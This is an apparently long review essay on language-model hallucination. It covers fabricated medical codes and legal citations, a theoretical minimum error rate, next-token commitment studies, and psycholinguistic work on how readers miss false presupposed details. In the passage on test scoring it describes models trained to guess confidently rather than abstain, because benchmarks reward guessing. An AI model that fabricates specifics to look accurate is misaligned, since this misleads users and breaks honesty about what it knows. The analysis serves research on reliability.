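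Some of these codes were real but came from outside SNOMED CT. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests, and one of these was the correct LOINC code for MCV. A program that checks codes against SNOMED CT would still count it as invented.

The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, which a program can calculate from the others. In the paper's tables, nearly all the nonexistent codes broke the catalogue's formatting rules, almost always because this digit was wrong. The paper's conclusion gives the share as only about a third, so the exact figure is unclear. A program can reject any code that breaks these rules without looking it up.

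But codes that exist can also be wrong. The table shows the results per 100 codes when the researchers marked the phrases and the model only had to supply the number.

| Model | Correct | Does not exist | Exists, but does not match the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 14 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 14 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 19 | 42 |

Checking whether each code exists would therefore catch only a fifth to a third of the errors. The last column probably overstates the models' mistakes, since Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing program, which supplied many of the reference labels. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than the program did would count as wrong. Even so, nonexistent codes are probably a minority of the errors.

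### Does looking things up change the kind of error?

A model that can search is less likely to invent a source, but it can still attach a real one to the wrong statement. The study of medical codes comes closest to measuring this. In one version of the experiment, the models first picked out phrases, then chose a code for each phrase from five retrieved from the catalogue. Invented codes almost disappeared. Each Claude model produced one, and GPT-5.2 produced none.

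The choice of codes improved much less. Born and colleagues scored how closely the coded text matched the reference labels, from 0 to 100. Retrieval raised the scores from 5–9 to 12–15, whereas a dictionary-based program scored 50. Missed phrases also lower the score, so it doesn't show exactly how many of the chosen codes were wrong. The correct code may also have been missing from the five options.

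UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering had error rates of 17% to 33%. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes these errors as incorrect or "misgrounded" answers, so the rates do not measure how often the tools cite a real case for the wrong point. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases, often cite cases that do not support the stated principle.

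Search does not always prevent fabrication either. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026, and the *Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

The two most detailed audits of scientific references leave the question open. Topaz and colleagues tested models without search, Rao and Callison-Burch tested models with it, and neither team checked whether the cited papers supported the statements. Their results are also hard to compare because Rao and Callison-Burch named a real paper in every prompt. *Report One in 277 PubMed Indexed Papers in 2026 Shows Fabricated References* (Price, 2026) quotes a researcher who called inaccurate but not wholly invented references the "bigger and more important problem".

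Rules that focus on whether a source exists may miss real sources cited for claims they don't support. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 court rule that requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read this as covering only a case's name, volume and page number, and not whether the case supports the claim.

Models can be very unreliable about what a real source says. Liu and colleagues checked 300 answers from a 2024 dataset in which models stated a case's main holding, given only its citation and year. They confirmed 42 as correct. The models were older and could not look up the cases, so the result shows how poorly models can do without the text but does not measure how current search tools perform.

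Search could also lead models to cite more real sources that do not support the text, without making them worse at matching sources to statements. Suppose that, without search, 40 of a model's 100 references do not exist and 10 of the 60 real ones do not support the text. With search, 2 do not exist and 16 of the 98 real ones do not support the text. The number of unsupportive real sources rises from 10 to 16, but their share of all real sources stays at about one in six. A fair test would ask the same model the same questions with and without search, have experts read every real source it cites, and compare that share.

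## Why would a model invent facts at some words and not others?

Like references and medical codes, ordinary sentences combine a regular form with arbitrary content, though less visibly. A model can learn from millions of sentences that a year often follows "joined the observatory in", but it can learn the right year for Kovel only from a text about Kovel. It can therefore learn the form of a statement much better than its details.

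### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate from this difference. It extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023), which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". Both results concern base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to act as assistants.

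The minimum applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast two statements. Someone who has never seen 2.345754 compared with 8.754 can still use the rules of arithmetic to tell that it is smaller, but no rule gives the year in which *The Shining* came out.

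The minimum depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text, because that number indicates how many other facts are missing. The model can still be right about the facts that appear once. Suppose a training set has ten statements of birthdays, five of them Einstein's, three Marie Curie's and one each for two obscure astronomers. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are about somebody who appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing therefore estimates a 20% chance that the next such statement would be about somebody new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so if it writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

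Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate on such questions is at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

- *N* is the number of training statements.
- *s* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*.
- *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday).
- δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text.

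If a training set has 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of them about people who appear once, and δ is 0.01, the model gets at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.17, or 17%, of birthdays wrong. With a million statements and the same *s*, the minimum falls to about 7%. With 10,000, it falls below zero, so the result no longer guarantees any errors. The popular version of the result, that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. It is a good approximation because Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-matched model can keep its errors to about *s*.

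The last term, δ, shows why the model guesses at all. A model that gave the right birthday for everybody in its training data and answered "I don't know" for everybody else would make no errors. But it would imitate the training text poorly, because a sentence there about a new person's birthday nearly always has a date. Its δ would be about 0.20, which cancels the minimum. Training rewards base models for matching the text, so they do not behave like this. Fabrication is thus a side effect of imitating text well, even when every statement in that text is true.

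The proof also assumes that each question has one right answer, unrelated to all the others, and that the answer can be written in only one way. Few details in a biography are so arbitrary. The year Kovel joined the observatory must fall within her working life, so a model that has learned when she was born can narrow the choice, and its guesses will be right more often than they would be under the proof's assumptions. Uzunoglu and colleagues relax the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In their experiments on materials and DNA, models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more correct predictions about things they had never seen. The same tendency to go beyond the training data can produce discoveries as well as fabrications.

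Simulations support the basic relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared only once, and fabrication rose roughly in proportion to that share. Repeating about 6% of the training examples halved fabrication in some cases and made the model's probabilities match the text less well, as the δ term implies.

The theory fits some kinds of facts better than others. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of their paper, points out that models rarely invent the capital of a country, since training text names most capitals many times. Dates of birth and death, by contrast, may appear only in a single obituary. A paper's title usually appears in several places because authors publicise their work, so the theorem gives little reason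 to expect errors in references, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem counts wrong answers without identifying which words in them are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o was asked about Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but invented the title and gave the year as 2002 instead of 2001. This may be because a university's name appears beside the names of many people who worked or studied there, while a dissertation's title belongs to one person.

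### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

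The scoring can make a less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

Leaderboards that count only correct answers also penalize a simple safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a scoring rule that deducts a point for each wrong answer. These scores imply that its errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%.

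They propose stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The experiment shows that such scoring would favour the safeguard, but not that models trained under it would fabricate less. Nobody seems to have tested that at the scale of a leading model.

The incentive to guess probably affects some words more than others. A test that asks for a date gives no credit for "sometime in autumn", so a model that has learned to score well will write "September 30". In longer answers, the same habit would put the errors in exact dates, names and figures, where a vaguer phrase could have been true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that fabrication is not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

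### The step at which the model chooses

Next-token probabilities show more directly where an answer goes wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found that entropy is close to zero at most tokens of an answer, because the words so far nearly determine the next one, but rises sharply at a few points. In one of their examples, it rises early, where the model settles on Britain as the subject, and again later, where it chooses the name "Nicola". They use the term "commitment step" for the point where the model writes the first token of the answer itself.

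High entropy is only a rough guide to where this step occurs. In 500 full-sentence answers from a small Qwen model, average entropy was highest at the commitment step, but entropy peaked there in only 20% of individual answers. Entropy at that step was also similar for right and wrong answers.

One reason is that a right answer may have several names. For a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model's probabilities for the first token were:

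| First token | Probability | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 | An accepted name |
| C | 0.131 | An accepted name |
| St | 0.115 | An accepted name |
| Mos | 0.312 | A wrong answer |

The accepted names have a total probability of 0.49, well above the 0.312 for "Mos", which presumably begins "Moscow". But the software in this study always picked the single most probable token, so it picked "Mos", which was more probable than any one of the accepted names. If the software had picked at random in proportion to the probabilities, the answer would have started correctly about half the time.

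Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the possible first tokens of the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. They counted these failures in nine instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The table shows the results for six of them, each tested on 3,000 short questions.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Of these, wrong from the first token |
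|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 |
| Llama 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |
| Qwen 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 |
| Qwen 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |

The share rises with model size, from 16% to 47%. The number of these failures rises too, even though larger models make fewer errors overall. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often "misfire" on things they know.

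### Did the model have the right answer?

The last column of the table casts doubt on this conclusion. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote a correct first token and then went wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the measure counts all the probability on "Adam" towards Adam Smith, though it may have been for Adam Levine. The same would happen whenever a right and a wrong answer both begin with "Saint", "Sir" or "The". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate these cases.

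A larger model could score higher on this measure without getting more answers right. If it has learned that the question is about an economist called Adam, or that British prime ministers are often called "Sir", it will put more probability on the right first token but may still get the surname wrong.

Some of the 80% may be correct names in a form missing from the list of accepted names used for grading. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, about four-fifths of these answers matched an accepted name for at least two tokens, and the model was then almost certain how to continue. Yeom and colleagues give "George Washington Carver" as an example, where the right answer is George Washington. But they graded answers by matching text against the list, and the usual way to do this is to pass any answer that contains an accepted name. If they used that method, "George Washington Carver"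 would have passed.

Errors that were wrong from the first token are better evidence, but they make up only 3% to 10% of all errors. In large models, few of them occur because the right answer's probability is split among its accepted names. The wrong token typically had about 1.45 times the combined probability of all the right answer's first tokens in Llama 70B, and about 1.65 times in Qwen 72B. When Yeom and colleagues grouped tokens by meaning before choosing, they corrected only about 2% of these errors in the two models.

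They also compared these errors with correct answers that passed the same 0.2 threshold. In Qwen 9B, the most probable right token had an average probability of 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. In their summary, they describe the two groups as having matched support for the right answer, but in an appendix they report total support of about 0.26 and 0.79. The simplest explanation is that the model gave the right answer a lower probability when it got the question wrong.

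It is also unclear whether the finding extends to full sentences. The main text reports that when the model's full-sentence answer was wrong, it had given the right answer an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step. An appendix describes what appears to be the same experiment but reports that the right answer had almost no probability at any step. For now, the safest conclusion is narrower than the paper's. It is that many errors begin at an identifiable token where several options had appreciable probability, and that in a minority of cases the right answer was clearly among them.

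### Why wrong answers can look certain

Instruction tuning makes models more confident when they choose the wrong token. Among errors that began at the first token, the average probability of the wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 0.30.

Model size, rather than instruction tuning, seems to make commitment failures more common. Tuning seems to affect how certain they look. In the Llama base models, these failures' share of errors rose with model size from 18% to 40%, close to the rise in the tuned versions. The base and tuned versions of Qwen 72B have almost the same share (42% and 41%). This evidence comes from only two model families, and the largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones.

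The change in confidence fits the account of Kalai and colleagues. They reproduce OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, whose probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. A poorer match could help if it came from the model abstaining more often than its training text does, but tests that reward guessing encourage definite answers instead. A fabricated year in a modern assistant's reply may therefore have low entropy, unlike in the earlier Kovel example, where eight years were equally likely.

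### Changing the answer midway

If a model settles on an answer at one token, interfering there should change what follows. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Of 61 prompts, each run 20 times, 27 produced both right and wrong continuations. One was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". The model correctly continued with Naypyidaw 3 times and gave a wrong answer 17 times, typically Yangon, the capital until the mid-2000s.

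The right and wrong continuations usually parted at the first token. Akarlar then copied the model's internal state, the numbers it computes at one layer, from one run into another:

1. Take a run that gave the right answer and one that gave a wrong answer to the same prompt.
2. At a chosen layer and token, replace the state in one run with the state from the other.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether the answer has changed.

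At the most effective layer for each direction, putting a "wrong" state into a right answer made it wrong in 87.5% of trials, while putting a "right" state into a wrong answer corrected it in 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a model easily starts fabricating and has difficulty recovering.

These figures come from 24 trials each, on eight prompts, and are the best results from 28 layers. Elsewhere in the paper, the reported rates for the same layer and token are around 60% for spoiling and from 12.5% to 33.3% for repair. Spoiling was more common throughout, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

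The gap is harder to interpret because Akarlar checked that states from unrelated prompts repaired few wrong answers (12.5%), but not how many right answers they spoiled. Almost any disturbance might spoil a right answer. When Akarlar ran the eight prompts again without disturbing the model, only 10.4% of the answers were right. If a disturbance made the model choose its answer again, most right answers would become wrong even if the model had no special tendency to fabricate.

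Repair may be easier when the model has been given a document containing the right answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied real errors from RAGTruth, in which models had contradicted or gone beyond a supplied document. The researchers restarted three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters just before the false detail. Without intervention, the models wrote the supported detail in 29% of the cases selected for repair. Quadrupling the document's influence on the token at that point raised the share to 58%, while a random change of the same strength produced 25%.

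In a related test, removing the document's influence cut the rate of supported details from about 62% to between 8% and 14%. The document therefore strongly affected these few tokens, even in passages where a model had originally made an error. This fits the conjecture that copying a detail from the document protects against fabrication, but the protection depends on how strongly the model relies on the document when it writes that word.

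### What grammar adds

The statistical account explains which facts a model lacks, and the commitment step shows where it settles on an answer. Grammar could connect the two, because once a model has written "Kovel was born in", it has to supply a place or a year, even if it never learned one, and "I don't know" does not fit. This is an inference, since no study appears to have tested whether grammar itself causes fabrications.

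In the Kovel sentence, the demands vary from word to word:

| Text so far | What has to follow | Can common patterns supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "who trained under" | A teacher | No |
| "joined" | Something to join | Only partly: an astronomer probably joined an observatory |
| "joined the Lisbon observatory" | Nothing: the clause could end here | – |
| "joined the Lisbon observatory in" | Usually a year | No |
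| "catalogued 412 variable" | A noun | Yes: "stars" |

This would explain why content words have higher error rates than prepositions, and why a year is safe when the question supplies it. It would also explain false causal links, since a sentence needs a reason after "because".

The third row matters because a date is optional. A model can leave it out until it writes "in". After that it can still be vague ("in the early 1930s"), although such phrases are rarer in biographies and score lower on tests. Once a model writes "joined", however, English requires an object. If grammar affects where models invent facts, it should be easier for a model to avoid inventing dates than to avoid inventing employers or teachers.

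Akarlar's 61 prompts provide some indirect support. Twenty-two were unfinished sentences about things that do not exist, such as "The Edict of Valstrom, proclaimed in 1534, declared that". About nine in ten of the continuations were fabrications. But Akarlar did not ask the model questions with the same content, so the sentence form may not have caused the fabrications. The model was also small, and a prompt that describes an edict in detail implies that it was real.

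Kalai and colleagues reject explanations that blame fabrications on openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on". Their theorem sets a minimum for the number of wrong answers from any program that imitates the distribution of text, even one that produces whole sentences at once. Such a program would still have to give some probability to each possible birthday. Grammar therefore cannot be the basic reason that models fabricate, but it could still determine which words are false, because the structure of a sentence determines where the answer has to appear.

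A more serious difficulty is that a model may look ahead. If it wrote "in" only when it had a year available, the preposition would show that the model had the fact and would not force it to guess. Akarlar's results are only weak evidence that the model anticipates a missing detail. Its internal state before it wrote anything predicted how often it would go wrong on a prompt, with a correlation of 0.78, but that state mainly distinguished kinds of prompt, such as arithmetic and invented history. Among the prompts about nonexistent things, it did not predict which ones would go wrong more often.

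An experiment could test the grammatical explanation. Researchers would ask a model when each of several thousand people joined an institution, and keep those for whom it answers "I don't know". The model would then continue two openings for each person, such as "Marta Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory" and "Marta Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in". If it usually ends the first sentence without a date but completes the second with a false year, the preposition is causing a guess that the model would otherwise avoid. If it adds false years just as often after the first opening, something else, such as its training, is causing the model to add dates. A third version could ask the model to write "in an unknown year" whenever it has no date, to test whether an acceptable way to finish the sentence is enough to prevent the error.

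## Do fabrications go unnoticed when they are presented as background?

How much a phrase needs checking depends on how often a model gets that kind of phrase wrong and how often readers catch the error. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 main statements wrong, and readers catch 8 of those errors. Suppose it also gets 6 of every 100 side remarks wrong, and readers catch only 2. The model makes more errors in the main statements, but the side remarks leave readers with 4 false beliefs, compared with 2 from the main statements.

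Studies can't easily separate how often background material contains errors from how often readers miss them, because annotators are readers too. If annotators overlook errors in background material, a study will report too low an error rate for it. Annotators do miss some errors. Cattan and colleagues found mistakes in seven news summaries where earlier annotators had marked none.

### Words that take something for granted

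Linguists use the term *trigger* for a word or construction that signals a presupposition. Each of these sentences about Kovel has a different one:

| Trigger | Sentence | What the writer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | Kovel joined *the* Lisbon observatory. | Lisbon had an observatory. |
| "realise" | Kovel *realised* that the old catalogue was wrong. | The old catalogue was wrong. |
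| "again" | Kovel joined the observatory *again* in 1931. | She had joined it before. |
| "stop" | Kovel *stopped* cataloguing stars in 1950. | She had been cataloguing stars. |
| "after" | *After* she left Trieste, Kovel studied astronomy. | She left Trieste. |
| Cleft | *It was* in 1931 *that* Kovel joined the observatory. | She joined it at some time. |

The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence and check whether the presupposition is still implied. "Kovel did not join the observatory again in 1931" still implies that she had joined it before. *NOPE* (Parrish, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to 1,279 passages of American English. Readers saw either the original sentence or its negation and rated how likely the presupposition was to be true. The majority verdict stayed the same in 96% of cases for time clauses with words like "before", and in 79%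 for verbs beginning with "re-", such as "reconnect". The figure was only 31% for verbs like "realise", but that group also included "think" and "say", which don't normally presuppose what follows them. Words therefore vary in how strongly they signal a presupposition, and a list of them would not reliably find every one.

Readers often learn new facts from presuppositions, as with the sick cat in Krifka's example. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker analysed presuppositions in the 1970s as part of the common ground, and in 1979 David Lewis named the listener's silent adjustment to them *accommodation*. Challenging the speaker instead interrupts the conversation, as Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*.

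Negating a sentence's main claim also leaves its side remarks unchanged. Someone who writes "Marta Kovel, who trained under a Trieste clockmaker, did not join the Lisbon observatory" still claims that she trained under a clockmaker. But linguists usually distinguish side remarks from presuppositions, because a writer can add a side remark without assuming that the reader already knows it. In contrast, "The clockmaker who trained Kovel lived in Trieste" presupposes that a clockmaker trained her, because the writer uses the "who" clause, without commas, to identify the clockmaker.

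The original Kovel sentence therefore has both kinds of background. It presupposes the Lisbon observatory and mentions the training in Trieste as a side remark.

### Readers miss wrong details outside the focus

In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked students "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that Noah sailed the Ark and had been warned that some questions would contain wrong names. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a review of two decades of research on this "Moses illusion", reports that the students missed the wrong name 52% of the time, across only four questions.

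People miss a wrong name only when it is close to the right one. Nobody fell for the question when it named Nixon instead of Moses. According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that people first check whether a question roughly matches what they know, and look more carefully only if something seems off. Fabricated details will often pass the first check. For example, a model that gets Kovel's year wrong is more likely to write 1933 than 1733.

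Erickson and Mattson wondered whether people missed the error because the question drew their attention to the number of animals. They turned the questions into statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and the share of missed errors fell to 26.5%. Since people still missed errors, they concluded that focus was not the root cause. But they had also switched from a computer, which showed each question for five seconds, to printed booklets. In a later experiment, students missed 36% of the errors in booklet questions, so the change to statements may account for less than half of the drop.

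The conclusion about focus was also premature. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, object that a statement has a focus too, and that readers may still have taken the number of animals to be the point. Brédart and Modolo tested this in French in 1988 by using clefts to move the focus:

- "It was *Moses* who took two animals of each kind on the Ark."
- "It was *two animals of each kind* that Moses took on the Ark."

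Participants missed 9% of the errors when the wrong name was in focus and 34% when something else was. The sentence with something else in focus also presupposes that Moses took animals on the Ark, so the experiment tested presupposition as well as focus.

However, the two clefts differ in grammatical difficulty, which could have affected the result. In 1989, Brédart and Docquier avoided this problem by keeping the grammar the same and putting either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals, and the difference remained. Kamas, Reder and Ayers later found that capitals can also make people readier to report an error whether or not there is one. In one of their experiments, capitals reduced missed errors only from 32% to 27%, and Büttner, summarizing the work, attributes part of that reduction to this readiness.

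Baker and Wagner tested whether people notice false facts in side remarks. They chose facts that most students knew, changed one word to make each fact false, and put it in either the main clause or a "who" or "which" clause between commas. A sentence about the supposed benefits of bloodletting included the side remark "generally accomplished with the aid of rats", where "rats" replaces "leeches". In the first experiment, 32 students listened to sentences and called each one true or false. In the second, 63 students read short paragraphs and underlined anything false, with no time limit. The researchers then tested what each student knew and discounted errors that the student could not have recognised.

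The table shows the share of errors that participants missed in the four main comparisons.

| Experiment | Error in the focus or main clause | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Clefts (Brédart and Modolo) | 9% | 34% |
| Underlined capitals (Brédart and Docquier) | 14% | 32% |
| Spoken sentences (Baker and Wagner) | 11% | 19% |
| Paragraphs (Baker and Wagner) | 20% | 31% |

If a model made as many errors in side remarks as in main clauses, about 55% more of them would go undetected in the side remarks, based on the last row. The difference would be larger if side remarks were also wrong more often, as peripheral sentences in summaries probably are.

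When the researchers asked afterwards what the paragraphs had said, the students recognised about nine in ten of the false facts, wherever these had appeared. They had therefore read the side remarks without comparing them with what they knew.

### Does position matter to the reader?

In Baker and Wagner's sentences, the side remark always came before the end of the main clause, so readers might simply have paid more attention to the end of the sentence. To test this, the researchers gave other students sentences with two equal clauses joined by "and". Students caught 78% of the errors in the first clause and 79% in the second, so detection depended on the clause's grammatical role rather than its position.

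Other experiments also found that the position of an error had little or no effect on whether people noticed it. In a Dutch study from 1997, participants missed 25% of closely related substitutions near the start of a statement and 24% near the end. Büttner varied the position of the wrong word in English and in German and found no significant effect. Yeh and colleagues measured a rise in fabrications towards the end of a sentence, but these experiments show no clear matching change in how often readers notice errors.

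Depending on the wording, people can miss an error even when it is in the main question. In 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an air crash. About 60% noticed that survivors don't need burying, but only 17.5% noticed when the question referred to the "injured", the "wounded" or the "maimed". These words also imply that the people are alive, but less directly. Only 23% noticed the problem when the question was about the "surviving dead". In another version, people noticed the problem much more often after a bicycle crash (73% to 93%) than after a plane crash (26% to 46%), presumably because burial is less expected after a bicycle crash.

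### When background helps a reader find an error

Presenting an error as background can make readers more likely to notice it. Baker and Wagner describe a 1982 experiment in which one sentence contradicted the sentence before it. For example, a passage described fluctuations in political opinion and then mentioned stability. Readers caught the contradiction more often when the second sentence presented the stability as given, by calling it "this stability".

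The likely reason is that "this" makes readers search for the earlier mention, as Clark and Haviland described, and they find that it contradicts what they are reading. Readers in the other experiments had to compare a detail with their general knowledge, and nothing in the sentence prompted them to do so. Readers may therefore find a model's error easier to catch in the given part of a sentence than elsewhere if it contradicts the rest of the answer, but harder if it contradicts only the outside world.

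These experiments also depended on participants knowing the right answer. Hardly any reader knows when Kovel joined the observatory, so most readers of her biography could catch a wrong year only by looking it up. Background wording might make them less likely to do so, but none of these experiments tested that. The participants were also looking for errors, unlike most readers of a chatbot's answer. In an earlier study, Baker gave students a passage that called Ronald Reagan a former governor of Montana. When the students were told only to underline anything hard to understand, 24% noticed the error, compared with 51% after a warning that some facts would be wrong.

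### Readers can come to remember a false presupposition

Readers may also later mistake a presupposition for their own memory. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a video of a car accident that had no barn in it. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", and asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

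Perhaps the word "barn" alone was enough. Loftus tested this with another 150 students, a film and five things that were not in it. One group answered questions that presupposed these things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group answered direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A third group answered neither. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions:

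| Earlier questions | Said they had seen the missing thing |
|---|---|
| Presupposed it | 29.2% |
| Asked about it directly | 15.6% |
| Did not mention it | 8.4% |

Merely mentioning something accounts for about a third of the increase from 8.4% to 29.2%, and presupposing it accounts for the rest. Even so, most students did not report the things that were missing from the film. The questions came from an experimenter who appeared to know what was in the film. Listeners have less reason to accept a presupposition from somebody who may be ignorant or dishonest, so the effect of a chatbot's presuppositions probably depends on how much the reader trusts it.

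### Models also accept false presuppositions

A user's question can also contain a false presupposition, which the model then has to notice. Sieker and colleagues tested this in German with 1,104 questions, each of which presupposed that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the right-wing AfD resented the fact that its co-leader had held a language course at the centre-right CDU's conference, although the co-leader had not done so.

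The questions used 23 triggers of seven types, including verbs like "regret", words like "again", possessives and time clauses. The researchers put each trigger into a plain question, a negated question and a question with a word like "possibly". They asked each model every question three times and judged by hand whether its answer rejected the presupposition.

| Model | Rejected | Accepted | Unclear |
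|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50.05%, but this appears to be a misprint, because the three categories add up to 100% only with the lower figure.

GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition most often after verbs like "regret" (14%), and Llama most often with words like "again" (67%), but trigger type had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Plausibility mattered much more, as it did with Moses and Nixon. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the false presuppositions about ordinary activities, such as giving a speech, and only 2% of those about odd ones, such as karaoke.

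All three models are old, and two were small even then, so current models may do much better. There were also no control questions with true presuppositions, so a useless model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. This is a practical concern, since *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general.

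Other tests suggest that the problem also occurs with health questions and images. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the wording presupposed them more strongly, and adds that even models trained to find false presuppositions have struggled to do so reliably. Models that reason before they answer are better at judging claims that a user states outright, but they may still miss claims that the user takes for granted. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, sorted false premises about images into 13 subtypes and found that models which handle both images and text still struggled to recognise them. Training the models on such questions improved the results significantly.

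### A false premise puts the error at the start

Suppose that Kovel worked at the Lisbon observatory until she died, and a user asks "Why did Kovel leave the Lisbon observatory in 1935?" A model that accepts the premise might reply:

*Kovel left the Lisbon observatory in 1935 because its funding had run out.*

The user supplied everything before "because", and the model treats it as given, so the answer is about a departure that never happened. The model adds only the reason, which may be true on its own if the observatory did run out of money that year. In that case, the false words come at the start of the sentence and the true ones at the end, the reverse of the pattern in HalluEntity.

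More often, the model will probably invent the ending as well. When Llama accepted the question's false premise about the language course, it also invented the claim that some AfD members had criticised the event as cooperation with a party they reject.

An annotator who labels individual words can miss the problem when the answer is shorter. If the model replies only "Its funding had run out", every word may be true, but the user will still believe that Kovel left. The annotator would have to read the question to see what is wrong.

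HalluEntity had little chance of showing such errors, because its prompts gave ChatGPT little more than the name of a real person. These errors may also be rare in ordinary use. If 5 in 100 questions contained a false premise and a model accepted 10% of them, as GPT-4o did in the German test, only one answer in 200 would start from a false premise. But in those answers, a reader who followed the advice to check the end of the sentence would be looking in the wrong place.

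A model's own errors can move to the start of a later sentence in the same way. Suppose a model wrongly writes "Kovel joined the Porto observatory" and continues "The Porto observatory made her its director in 1940." Porto is new information in the first sentence and given information in the second, where the model can copy it correctly and still be wrong. Material is therefore safe to copy only if it was true originally, whether it came from the user or the model.

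### How often are fabrications presupposed?

No published study appears to have counted how many of a model's fabrications are presupposed and how many are asserted. The closest evidence is on how often models use presuppositions. In *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) compared eight speeches by French and Italian politicians with eight that GPT-4 wrote in their style. They counted only presuppositions with a political slant, such as criticism of an opponent or an opinion on an issue.

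GPT-4 used more of these per 1,000 words than the politicians did. It relied heavily on verbs that describe a change, often in stock phrases. For example, "We must build a Europe that listens" presupposes that Europe does not listen yet. Six such verbs appeared 17 times in GPT-4's speeches in the style of the Italian politician Elly Schlein, compared with twice in Schlein's own. For Emmanuel Macron, the counts were closer, at 13 and 10.

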